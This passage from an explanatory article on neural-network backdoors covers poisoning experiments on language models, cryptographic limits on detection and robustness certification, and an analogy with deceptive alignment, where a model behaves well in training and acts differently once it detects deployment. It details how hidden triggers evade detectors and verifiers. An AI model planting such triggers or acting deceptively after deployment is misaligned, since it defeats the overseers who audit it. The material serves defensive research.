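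$$h_S(x) = B(\mathbf{Train}(S),\, x).$$

This function takes labelled examples of $V$, trains a model on them, and uses the model to predict $V$ on new inputs. In other words, it is a learning algorithm for $V$. If the backdoor fails to fire on a fraction $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and fires by mistake on a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs, the learner's error is

$$\Pr[h_S(x) \ne V(x)] \le \varepsilon_1 \Pr[V(x)=1] + \varepsilon_0 \Pr[V(x)=0].$$

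For example, a backdoor that fires on 95% of triggers and 2% of other inputs gives a learner that is wrong 3.5% of the time when half the inputs are triggers.

If efficient poisoning can install a rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn that rule efficiently by rerunning the attacker's training procedure. Efficient poisoning therefore cannot install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. A secret key does not change this, because a defender who sees the inputs also sees any key that arrives with them, and a key in a poisoned model's weights can only have come from the labels.

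The proof takes a few lines and assumes nothing about the network's architecture, but it depends on counting both missed triggers and malicious answers to ordinary inputs. A model that gives the malicious answer to every input has not learned $V$, even though it responds to every trigger, and it would be easy to notice.

### Four language models and two secret rules

Kaneko tested the prediction on four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023, and both rules had the form

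$$V_w(x) = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad \langle w, x\rangle \bmod 1024 \;\ge\; 512$$

where $w$ was a secret list of 16 numbers. For the easy rule, $w$ was 1 in one secret position and 0 elsewhere, so the rule asked whether the number in that position was at least 512. A learner has only 16 possibilities to check. For the hard rule, all 16 entries of $w$ were random, which gives $2^{160}$ possibilities. Recovering $w$ from examples is then a problem called learning with rounding, a close relative of the lattice problem LWE.

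The attacker fine-tuned each model to output a fixed phrase whenever the rule held. The defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, with the same number of labelled examples, to predict whether the rule held. The table gives accuracies with 10,000 triggers, where guessing would achieve 50%.

| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
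| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

With only ten triggers, neither side did much better than guessing on either rule. As the number of triggers grew, both sides improved together on the easy rule, but neither improved on the hard one. The attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised many of them without finding a rule that worked on new inputs. Llama, for instance, produced the phrase on 30% of new triggers and 30% of other new inputs.

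A second experiment used rules that required between one and ten fixed strings to appear together in a text. Kaneko measured how many examples each side needed to reduce its error to 5%, trying six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000. The typical sample sizes the attacker and defender needed were the same or one step apart. Three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style and word statistics as triggers, gave a similar result. The attacker's accuracy averaged 86%, 79% and 90%, and the defender's averaged 84%, 80% and 88%.

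These experiments show only what fine-tuning can find. Lists of 16 numbers are far too short for cryptographic security, so an efficient specialised algorithm might recover the hard rule where fine-tuning failed. The models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. The theorem does not depend on either limitation, but the experiments give little evidence about how complicated a rule poisoning could install in a much larger model.

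### What the defender still needs

This theorem would be little help to the bank in the loan example, because the bank has no labelled triggers. Even if it could reconstruct Snoogle's rule from 10,000 labelled examples, it could not find triggers by sampling applications at random if each is a trigger with probability $2^{-100}$. Kaneko treats obtaining triggers and learning from them as separate problems, and addresses only the second. In practice, triggers might come from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour or from investigations after an attack.

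Kaneko also tried to obtain labels without knowing the rule. An existing program searched the backdoored model for strings likely to trigger the backdoor, and the model's responses supplied the labels. For rules with one or two required strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. For three to eight strings, the defender needed about one step more. With ten strings, most attempts failed to reach 5% error within 10,000 examples. The learning step was the same throughout, so the difference came from the difficulty of finding good examples.

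The theorem also does not help anyone notice that a backdoor exists. Reconstructing a rule and detecting a backdoor are separate tasks, and either can be easy when the other is hard. The random-feature backdoor is white-box undetectable, yet anyone who has a single trigger and its original input can recover the key. A poisoned model might likewise contain a simple rule that nobody thinks to look for. The theorem removes only the worry that a poisoner could install a rule that defenders cannot learn even with plenty of examples.

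### Functions that no efficient learner can find

The half of the dichotomy about unlearnable rules would be empty if every rule were learnable. Cryptography supplies rules that are not. A pseudorandom function is an efficiently computable function $F_s$, chosen by a random secret key $s$, that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random function $R$ by looking at outputs:

$$\big|\Pr[A^{F_s} = 1] - \Pr[A^{R} = 1]\big| \le \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

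Such functions exist if one-way functions do. Leslie Valiant observed in 1984 that they cannot be learned, according to the survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025). Suppose that an efficient algorithm, after seeing examples of $F_s$, could predict the function's one-bit output on new inputs with 60% accuracy. Given examples of a truly random function $R$, the same algorithm would be right only half the time on new inputs, because past outputs carry no information about future ones. On 10,000 new inputs, it would make about 6,000 correct predictions for $F_s$ and about 5,000, give or take 50, for $R$. Counting correct predictions would therefore tell the two functions apart, which the definition forbids.

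The obstacle is computational, because a few hundred examples determine the key but no efficient algorithm can find it from them. If the key has 256 bits, each wrong key agrees with a random-looking example about half the time, so after 300 examples the expected number of wrong keys that agree with all of them is $2^{256} \times 2^{-300}$, or about $10^{-13}$.

A small network can also contain a function that no efficient training procedure could have found from examples alone. The survey describes how Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov used lattice-based encryption to show that efficient algorithms cannot learn intersections of many half-spaces. A network with one hidden layer of threshold units can compute such an intersection, since each unit checks one linear inequality and the output checks that all of them hold.

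### Why gradient descent is weaker still

Real networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the average error. It fails on some functions that other efficient algorithms learn easily. The standard example is a parity. Choose a secret subset $T$ of $n$ input bits, write each bit as $+1$ or $-1$, and let

$$\chi_T(x) = \prod_{i \in T} x_i.$$

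Each example gives one linear equation about which bits belong to $T$, in arithmetic where $1 + 1 = 0$. Solving slightly more than $n$ of these equations reveals $T$.

Gradient descent sees only averages, and the averages contain almost no trace of $T$. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the network's output, and suppose that training minimises the average of $\frac12(\chi_T(x) - f_\theta(x))^2$ over random inputs. The derivative with respect to one weight $\theta_j$ depends on the secret only through the term

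$$c_T = \mathbf{E}\Big[\chi_T(x)\,\frac{\partial f_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta_j}\Big].$$

The $2^n$ possible parities are mutually uncorrelated and together form a complete set of axes for functions of $n$ bits. A version of Pythagoras's theorem, known as Parseval's identity, then gives

$$\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_T c_T^2 = \frac{1}{2^n}\,\mathbf{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial f_\theta(x)}{\partial\theta_j}\Big)^2\Big].$$

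For $n = 100$, the part of the gradient that depends on the secret is typically about $10^{-15}$ of the derivative's usual size. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds off far larger amounts, and detecting this part by averaging would take around $10^{30}$ examples. Training therefore moves the weights practically the same way whichever subset is secret. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) extended this reasoning to noisy gradient descent and showed that the final weights have nearly the same distribution as if the labels had been random.

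The limit is weaker for small subsets. There are only 161,700 ways to choose three bits out of 100, so the signal can be much stronger, but a defender can also check them all in moments. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that the proofs carry over to training on small batches of examples only with restrictions on numerical precision and batch size.

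Furman and colleagues also studied where training gets stuck, using a simplified type of network that can compute parities. They proved, with computer-checked proofs of the main theorems, that under a condition on the size of the weights, some small change can improve any bad solution. Training can still get stuck because the improvement may be tiny. Learning half of the parity barely reduces the error, and from there almost no signal guides training toward the other half. Near such a solution, moving a small distance reduces the error only in proportion to that distance raised to a power of at least $n/2$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, moving a distance of 0.1 would reduce the error by something like $10^{-50}$, ignoring constants.

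Training can also fail to learn a function that contains no secret. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) considered a fixed function that turns a list of signs into a number from 0 to 7. A standard fully connected network starts from random weights that are as likely to be positive as negative, so training works equally well if the same signs are reversed in every input. Learning the fixed function is therefore as hard as learning it with a secret pattern of reversed signs, which amounts to a cryptographic problem called learning parity with noise.

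### Hints make a large difference

All these results assume that training provides only inputs and final answers. Providing intermediate steps as well can make learning easier. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, split a parity of $k$ bits into a tree of two-bit parities and trained a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict every intermediate result. Each step is easy to learn because the network only has to find the two items that combine. They then hid the intermediate results one level at a time, and the network learned to produce the final answer directly. A 16-bit parity takes four stages, and the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the length of the input. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proved a similar result for a single-layer transformer.

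Experiments also indicate that success depends on the hints. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers that learned to write out intermediate steps computed parities perfectly on inputs of 8 to 256 bits. When the researchers erased the steps, accuracy fell to between 49.3% and 50.9%. Other transformers, which wrote no steps but received a running target throughout the input, solved the task in 15 of 18 training runs.

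The same effect extends beyond parities. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proved that if one-way functions exist, efficient algorithms cannot learn even very simple step-by-step models from inputs and final answers. But *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) points out that a full record of the steps can reveal enough to make learning easy. Kaneko's theorem does not cover training data that explain how to compute the rule, because its definition of poisoning allows only the labels to depend on the rule. An auditor could read the explanation if given those data, but not if given only the finished network.

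Not everything that looks random is hard to learn. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025), transformers learned to predict the output of widely used random-number generators that were not designed for cryptography. They succeeded even for generator settings they had never seen, although they needed a curriculum that introduced the problem gradually.

### Could honest training build a lock by itself?

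The hardness results do not rule out the possibility that training, without any attacker, could produce a network with a hidden lock, meaning behaviour that appears only on inputs no efficient search can find. They show that training cannot match a function whose key someone else chose. An accidental lock could have any key, so training would not have to match a particular function to produce one.

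Honest training already yields networks with one weakness of this kind, since the randomly drawn first layers that Bogdanov and colleagues studied almost always contain collisions that nobody can find. Those collisions come from compressing the input at random, not from training. By contrast, something would have to build a lock that checks for a particular input and then changes the network's behaviour.

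The researcher Paul Christiano gives an example of a backdoor that needs only a simple mechanism. A model behaves well until it sees the factors of a large published number that nobody has been able to factor. The model can memorise the number from its training text and check the factors with one multiplication, so it does not need to know them in advance. No tester can trigger the bad behaviour without factoring the number, yet a language model could learn every part of the mechanism for ordinary reasons. An inspector who could read the weights well enough might still find the mechanism, as with the signature backdoor, even without being able to trigger it.

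Honest training does not directly reward connecting the parts. If the factors never appear in the training data, a model makes exactly the same errors on that data with or without the lock, so the gradient of the average error favours neither version. The lock could arise only as a side effect of something else that training rewards. One possible source is a model that has learned to detect that it is in training.

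### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Deceptive alignment is the hypothetical case of an AI system that pursues its training objective during training because it has reasoned that good behaviour now will let it act differently later. The Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on AI safety, compares this with a backdoor in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. A model that behaves well everywhere corresponds to the clean network, the deceptive model to the backdoored one, and any clue that training is over to the trigger. In both cases the two models behave almost identically on ordinary inputs, so average performance does not distinguish them.

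If the analogy held fully, the 2022 results would mean that no efficient inspection of the weights could reliably identify a deceptive model. ARC draws this conclusion only under worst-case assumptions. The analogy treats the training process as an adversary, and Hilton (2024) calls this a worst-case assumption in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on the same work. ARC notes that an adversary without limits always wins, but any particular limit may be unrealistic.

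Gradient descent is much less able to hide a backdoor than a deliberate attacker is. Snoogle drew its weights from a distribution designed to make detection hard. Ordinary training isn't designed to do this, and its failure to learn parities suggests that it would not produce a comparable arrangement by chance. ARC agrees that precisely obfuscated cryptography is unlikely to emerge from training. Its concern is that trained networks are already obfuscated in a looser sense, because researchers still struggle to understand how they work. This makes the networks hard to inspect, but nobody has proved that they will remain so.

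The triggers also differ. Snoogle's customers prepare their inputs with a key, so Snoogle can make the trigger as rare as it likes. Nobody prepares inputs for a deceptive model, so unless its trigger is something like the factored number, the trigger has to be a clue that occurs naturally after deployment, such as news of recent events or access to real accounts. Auditors can imitate many of these clues, although a capable model might detect the imitation.

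Some defences that work against backdoors might not work against deception that arises from ordinary training. In ARC's formal version of the problem, the trigger is chosen at random, whereas a deceptive model's trigger would depend on its own reasoning. One defence in that formal setting is to train new models on the suspect model's answers and check whether they agree with it. But if ordinary training produced the deception, training again might reproduce it. Methods that favour simpler or more typical models might not help either, because they could favour the kind of general reasoning that leads to deception.

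The most useful difference is that an honest developer can watch the whole process. A planted backdoor stays hidden because its maker keeps the key, and anyone given the key can find it easily. In honest training nothing is withheld from the developer, who has the data, the random numbers and every intermediate version of the model. Hilton suggests looking for the moment when the unwanted behaviour enters. Certified random numbers would block the random-feature backdoor but would not help here, because nobody tampered with the numbers. Nobody has shown that watching is enough, since a developer can have the complete record of a training run without understanding it.

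### Large models have no agreed baseline

Applying the theorems to a large pre-trained model raises a more basic problem, because the proofs for random features rely on a baseline whose first-layer weights are independent Gaussian numbers. Nobody can describe with a formula how training shapes a large model's weights, and each training run costs too much for an inspector to collect many examples of clean models.

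Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) could therefore only conjecture that the changes they made to trained image classifiers in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* are undetectable. They describe the distribution of trained weights as an open problem. Choudhary and colleagues defend their noise-added baseline by arguing that a fair detector should accept any network that performs its task and contains no planted trigger.

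That argument is somewhat persuasive, but, as Eggen and colleagues object, it requires the client to accept a kind of network that ordinary training does not produce. A bank could refuse noisy networks, as it could obfuscated ones, although the proof does not establish whether the bank could recognise the noise.

The missing baseline is also a problem for the inspector. A direction in which the weights vary unusually much might be a planted key or something the network learned from its data, and without clean models for comparison, nobody knows how often it is the latter. Even if an inspector obtained 20 independently trained clean models and a test flagged none of them, the test's true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

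## What the results rule out for formal proofs

Suppose the bank buys a certifier $C$, a program that reads a network's weights and accepts or rejects the network. Acceptance should prove that changing a given application $x$ by at most $\gamma$ cannot alter the decision. A backdoored network lacks this property, because a trigger lies within $\gamma$ of $x$. If the backdoor is white-box undetectable and $C$ is efficient and sound, $C$ must also reject almost every honestly trained network.

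### From undetectability to incompleteness

The argument has three steps:

1. $C$ is sound, so it never accepts a backdoored network $\tilde h$.
2. $C$ is efficient and sees only the network, so it is one of the tests in the guessing game. Its acceptance rates on honest and backdoored networks therefore differ by at most some negligible $\varepsilon$.
3. The acceptance rate on honest networks $h$ is therefore negligible too:

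$$\Pr[C(h)=\text{accept}] \;\le\; \Pr[C(\tilde h)=\text{accept}]+\varepsilon \;=\; \varepsilon.$$

If 90% of honest networks have the property, a complete certifier would accept all of those, but $C$ accepts practically none, so it is sound but not complete. The bank could instead choose completeness over soundness, but a certifier that accepts 90% of honest networks also accepts at least $90\% - \varepsilon$ of backdoored ones. Allowing occasional mistakes doesn't help much. If $C$ wrongly accepts 1% of backdoored networks, it can accept at most slightly more than 1% of honest ones.

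The same calculation works for statistically undetectable backdoors, with the total variation distance in place of $\varepsilon$. At a distance of 0.1, a sound certifier can accept at most 10% of honest networks, and a certifier that accepts 90% of honest networks must also accept at least 80% of backdoored ones. These limits hold however long the certifier runs.

These results concern typical outputs of one baseline training algorithm. $C$ may still accept networks that the baseline almost never produces, such as one that is perfectly robust because it refuses every loan. The bank could also order a different training procedure, for which no undetectable backdoor exists.

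### Giving the certifier more time

A backdoor that is hidden only from efficient tests places no limit on a certifier with unlimited time. For a ReLU network, such a certifier can go through every combination of active and inactive units. The network is linear within each combination, so checking the property is a routine calculation. This method is sound and complete, but a network with 300 units has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations.

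Some certifiers fall between these extremes, taking slightly more than polynomial time. One that takes $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps needs $2^{81}$ of them at $n = 512$, which is enormous but far below $2^{512}$. The standard theorem doesn't exclude it. However, the reduction turns any certifier that accepts a noticeable share of honest networks into a lattice algorithm with a similar running time. Assuming that lattice problems need exponential time therefore rules out this certifier too.

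### Asking the trainer for a proof

The bank might instead ask Snoogle to supply a proof $\pi$ with the network, and check the proof with an efficient program $V$. Here soundness means that no string $\pi$ makes $V$ accept a network that lacks the property. The three-step argument no longer applies directly, because an inspector in the guessing game receives the network without $\pi$ and may be unable to find $\pi$.

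Pseudorandom generators show that this difference can matter. No efficient test can distinguish an output of the generator $G$ from a random string, but the seed is a short proof that the string came from $G$, and anyone can check it by running $G$ on the seed.

Obfuscated networks allow a proof of this kind. An honest trainer can reveal the original network and the random numbers that the obfuscator used. The client repeats the obfuscation and checks that the result matches the delivered network. Because obfuscation preserves the output on every input, the client can then certify the original network. A dishonest trainer cannot get a backdoored network certified this way, because the revealed network would have to respond to the same triggers and a sound certifier would reject it. Revealing the original defeats the purpose of obfuscating it, although a zero-knowledge proof could in principle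 convince the client without disclosure.

Random-feature networks offer no such escape, because their backdoor stays undetectable even if the trainer reveals all the random numbers $\rho$. Suppose that an honest trainer had an efficient algorithm $P$ for computing a proof from the network, the data and $\rho$. The inspector, who has all of these, could run $P$ and then $V$:

$$\Pr\big[V(h, P(h,\rho)) = \text{accept}\big] \;\le\; \Pr\big[V(\tilde h, P(\tilde h,\tilde\rho)) = \text{accept}\big] + \varepsilon \;=\; \varepsilon.$$

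The right-hand probability is zero because $V$ is sound. So an honest trainer who runs in polynomial time almost never has a valid proof of robustness. The trainer would have to spend more than polynomial time on the proof, or prove something else, such as where the random numbers came from.

### When honest networks lack the property too

A certifier that rejects an honest network has failed only if the network has the property being certified. In the construction of Bogdanov and colleagues, the property is that no two inputs produce outputs as close together as those the key produces. Nearly all honest networks also contain such pairs of inputs, so the claim is false for them, no one can supply a proof of it, and a sound certifier is right to reject them.

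This makes the limit from statistical distance almost redundant. With 10,000 inputs and 100 rows, a sound certifier with unlimited time could accept at most about 0.5% of these networks, well below the 10% that a distance of 0.1 would allow. Bogdanov and colleagues are correct that a backdoor like theirs would make it impossible to certify the robustness of such networks, but the networks have no robustness of this kind to certify. A proof about the function a network computes also cannot establish whether its trainer knows a collision.

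The bank can still prove narrower claims. For example, it can show that no two of 10,000 stored documents have nearly identical embeddings by comparing all 50 million pairs. But this doesn't protect against a new document that someone makes with the key.

### The 2022 roadblock

Goldwasser and colleagues concluded from their constructions that undetectable backdoors are a "significant theoretical roadblock" to certifying robustness. If an ideal training algorithm, whose classifiers have no adversarial examples, has an undetectable backdoor, then there is a classifier that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a robust one, even though every input to it has an adversarial example. They argued that this applies to any robust training algorithm anyone might invent.

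The reasoning is valid, but it needs a single training algorithm that meets two conditions. Its honest networks must be robust at some distance $\gamma$, and it must have an undetectable backdoor whose triggers lie within $\gamma$. The two main constructions differ on these conditions.

The signature backdoor meets both conditions for certifiers that only query the network, because it works with any training algorithm, including an ideally robust one. The obstacle to certification therefore applies to these certifiers, but a certifier that reads the weights can reject any network containing a signature verifier.

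The random-feature backdoor is undetectable even to someone who can see the weights, but its honest networks are not robust to changes as large as the triggers. Christ and Gunn's objection shows that an attacker without the key can fool these networks with a much smaller change. A certifier is correct to reject them at the triggers' distance, so the construction doesn't establish the roadblock.

Training the output weights with a provably robust method doesn't change this. Such a method protects against small changes to the features, but an attacker changes the input, and even a small change to the input makes its features almost unrelated to the original ones.

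Certification works at very small distances. The score of a random-feature network changes by at most $2\pi\sum_i |w_i|\,\|g_i\|$ per unit of distance. The certificate from this Lipschitz bound is also valid for a backdoored network, because the triggers lie far outside the certified distance.

The obfuscated networks of Kalavasis and colleagues come closest to the original claim. Their honest trainer can start from any training procedure, including a robust one, and the backdoor is white-box undetectable at a small distance. The roadblock exists if a client accepts obfuscated networks without a proof from the trainer. But none of these constructions shows that an ordinary training algorithm can meet both conditions against a certifier that reads the weights.

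### Worst-case hardness is a different obstacle

Proving that a network is robust is also hard for a reason unrelated to backdoors. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) shows how to turn a logic puzzle into a ReLU network. The puzzle has $n$ true-or-false variables and $m$ clauses, and each clause can be satisfied by any one of three variables. The network has $4n+2m+1$ units besides its inputs, so a puzzle with 100 variables and 430 clauses needs 1,261 units.

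When every input is 0 or 1, the network's output is the number of satisfied clauses. Any other input gives no higher output than rounding each of its numbers to 0 or 1 would. The output can therefore reach $m$ if the puzzle has a solution, and otherwise never exceeds $m-1$. Proving that the output never exceeds $m-1$ means proving that the puzzle has no solution. The general problem is co-NP-complete, so a counterexample is easy to check once found, but no efficient method can settle every case unless P equals NP.

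If P is not equal to NP, this worst-case result implies that every efficient verifier fails on some networks, but those networks may be encoded puzzles that no training run would produce. The cryptographic limit covers nearly all the networks from a specified training algorithm, but it relies on assumptions stronger than P not being equal to NP. Wurm notes that neither result implies the other.

A practical algorithm proving that P equals NP would make it possible to verify ReLU networks efficiently and to break the cryptography behind the 2022 backdoors. The limit for statistically undetectable backdoors would remain, because it doesn't depend on running time. If someone broke lattice cryptography without settling P versus NP, the worst-case obstacle to efficient verification would remain.

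Searching for a single trigger pattern that works across many inputs appears to be even harder. A detector has to decide whether there is a pattern that works for every input in some set. Wurm proved that when each entry of the pattern comes from a fixed list of values, this problem is complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, the next level of difficulty above NP. A detector therefore can't solve it with a reasonable number of ordinary robustness checks, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Ruling out such a pattern would not rule out the signature backdoor, because its triggers differ from input to input.

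Wurm describes a result by Soltanalian that applies to networks somewhat closer to typical ones. When a little random noise is added to every weight of a hard network, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average, unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP. So hard cases do not depend on perfectly tuned weights. But the noisy networks are still built from worst-case networks, and trained networks may be easier to verify.

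### How verifiers work

Practical verifiers calculate bounds on each unit's output, layer by layer. If a unit's input $z$ is between $-1$ and $1$, its ReLU output is at least 0 and at most $(z+1)/2$, the straight line joining the outputs at the two ends. Straight lines are useful because a verifier can add them and still account for how units depend on one another.

For example, consider the sum of $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$. Each term is at most 1, so a verifier that treats them separately can only prove that the sum is at most 2. The straight-line limits give

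$$\frac{z+1}{2} + \frac{-z+1}{2} = 1,$$

which is the true maximum. In larger networks the lines usually leave some slack. If the limits are too loose to settle the question, the verifier picks a unit and considers separately the cases in which its input is positive and negative. Each split makes the limits tighter but can double the number of cases, so 100 splits could produce $10^{30}$ of them. Verifiers usually avoid most of these by discarding every case that the limits already settle.

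### What verifiers proved in 2025 and 2026

The main comparison of these tools is an annual competition, which attracted eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The next edition compared thirteen tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Its main track contained 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit.

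The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the problems, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, solved 3,108. These success rates are a poor guide to networks in general, because the proposers chose the problems and often removed those that were too easy.

Certified accuracy, a more informative measure, is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the answer. One of the competition's organisers trained image classifiers to be easy to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives the results for three seven-layer networks. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the permitted change applies to every pixel at once.

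| Images | Permitted change per pixel value | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

A wider version of the first network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but its certified accuracy was only 60.3%, and verification timed out on 14.3% of the images. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers are well over 90% accurate, so a client who wants these proofs has to accept a less accurate classifier.

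The results are consistent with the cryptographic limit and show where it doesn't apply. Suppose Snoogle plants a backdoor in the first network, with a trigger within two levels of every image. A sound verifier could then certify none of the images, whereas it certifies about 66% of them in the honest network, so a client could tell the two networks apart by running the verifier on a few dozen images. If this honest network is typical, its training procedure has no undetectable backdoor that covers every image at that distance.

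Snoogle could get around this by settling for a backdoor that works only on the remaining 34% of images, or by using triggers that change some pixel values by three levels. The proofs cover only the images that the verifier certifies and only the distance that the client chose.

A signature backdoor could fit within the certified distance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and writing a 512-bit signature into their last binary digits changes each by at most one level. The verifier cannot prove robustness because the network isn't robust, and it cannot find a counterexample without forging a signature, so it would run out of time on every image. Verifiers also run out of time on networks without a backdoor, so a single timeout isn't proof of one, but hundreds in a row would be suspicious.

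### Size and trustworthiness

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 problems covered changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Most of the other networks were far smaller. The vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, had two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. They classified only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The task was to prove that changes of one level per pixel value made no difference. By comparison, the language models in Kaneko's poisoning experiments had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

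The competition includes a language task, but its proofs cover only the last part of the system. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The verifier proves that the classifier gives the same answer throughout a box containing the numbers for a sentence and some rewordings of it. A backdoor in the language model could turn a trigger sentence into numbers outside that box.

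Verifiers also contain bugs, so a tool based on a sound method can still give wrong results. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for the fourth-placed tool and 955 for an early prototype. One set of test problems includes hidden counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss, to catch tools that wrongly report a proof. Another tool, SobolBox, only queries the network and estimates the range of its outputs by searching for extremes. Its developer calls the resulting proofs "high-confidence but unsound". A signature backdoor would defeat this method because the search would never reach a trigger.

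Many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, but computers run it with limited precision, so rounding can make the network's actual output differ from the verifier's result for an input very close to the boundary. The competition also doesn't yet require tools to produce proofs that someone else can check, although the organisers name this as a long-term goal. Until it does, a client who relies on a verifier has to trust its code or run it personally.

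### Proofs about average accuracy

A backdoor doesn't necessarily prevent a proof that a network is accurate on average. The incompleteness argument depends on backdoored networks lacking the property being certified, but a backdoored loan program can still be 95% accurate, so a sound certifier may accept it along with honest programs.

The bank's held-out applications already give good evidence of accuracy. If 10,000 of them are chosen at random, the measured accuracy is within 1.6 percentage points of the true value with at least 99% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality.

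Compact proofs prove a lower bound on a network's average accuracy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) studies small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. One can prove the accuracy of such a network by running it on every possible list. With four numbers and 64 possible values for each, that takes about 16.8 million runs, and that number grows exponentially with the length of the list. A compact proof replaces most of these runs with an argument based on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's weights produce its behaviour.

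*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a method in which a researcher converts an explanation of the network into a program that takes the weights and computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A good explanation gives a minimum close to the true accuracy with little computation. The minimum is valid even if the explanation is poor, but it may then be too low to be useful. The bank could therefore use an explanation from Snoogle without trusting it. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) continued this work.

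A proof that guarantees 99.9999% accuracy does not rule out triggers that occur with probability $2^{-100}$. A lower bound on average accuracy excludes every error only if the error rate it allows is smaller than the probability of any single input. In the example with 16.8 million equally likely lists, the proof would have to guarantee an accuracy above $1 - 1/16{,}777{,}216$. For a loan program with a vast number of possible applications, this amounts to proving that the program never makes a mistake.

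Gross and colleagues found that a better understanding of the network made proofs shorter, but they tested only transformers with a single attention layer on this one task. The main obstacle was that small errors with no apparent structure accumulated. An explanation is never exact, and a proof has to allow for all the leftover errors having the same sign. A hundred errors of 0.01 could then add up to 1, although they would typically come to about 0.1 if their signs were random and independent. One option they suggest is to give up the worst-case guarantee and rely on heuristic arguments about the typical case.

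## What the results imply for heuristic estimates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has been developing heuristic estimators since 2022, partly to estimate how often a network does things too rare to show up in tests. Undetectable backdoors limit these estimates differently from how they limit proofs. An efficient estimator can be right about a network's average behaviour whether or not someone has planted a backdoor, but its answers to worst-case questions cannot depend on whether there is one.

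### Estimates that arguments can change

A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and answers "true", "false" or "don't know". In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of ARC define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a quantity $X$ and any number of arguments, and always returns a number:

$$\tilde{\mathbb{E}}(X, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_k)$$

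For a network, $X$ might be the error rate that its weights imply. With no arguments, the estimator returns a default guess. A proof checker needs only one valid proof, but a heuristic estimator has to weigh all the arguments together, because a new one can overturn the others.

The default guess comes from the presumption of independence, which sets $\mathbf{E}[XY]$ to $\mathbf{E}[X]\,\mathbf{E}[Y]$ until someone gives a reason not to. Suppose we want to estimate how many pairs of primes below a million differ by 2. About one in $\ln x$ of the numbers near $x$ is prime. If "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" are independent, both hold with probability $1/\ln^2 x$, and summing this over all $x$ below a million gives about 6,250 pairs. Someone then points out that when $x$ is an odd prime, $x+2$ is also odd and so more likely to be prime. Accounting for divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and so on raises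 the estimate by 32%, to about 8,250. The true number is 8,169.

The same method also gives about 6,250 pairs of primes that differ by 1. But the single observation that one of any two consecutive numbers is even lowers the estimate to 1, because the only such pair is 2 and 3.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu list properties that a good estimator should have. Its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, its estimates should be consistent with anything that someone proves, and irrelevant or repeated arguments should not affect them. They knew of no estimator with all the properties they wanted. They also do not expect every valid argument to improve an estimate. Suppose that one hidden correlation raises a loan program's rate of wrongful approvals from 1% to 3%, and another brings it back to 1%. The default estimate of 1% is then correct. An estimator given only the first correlation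 would move to 3%, and would return to 1% once given the second.

### Estimates from the weights alone

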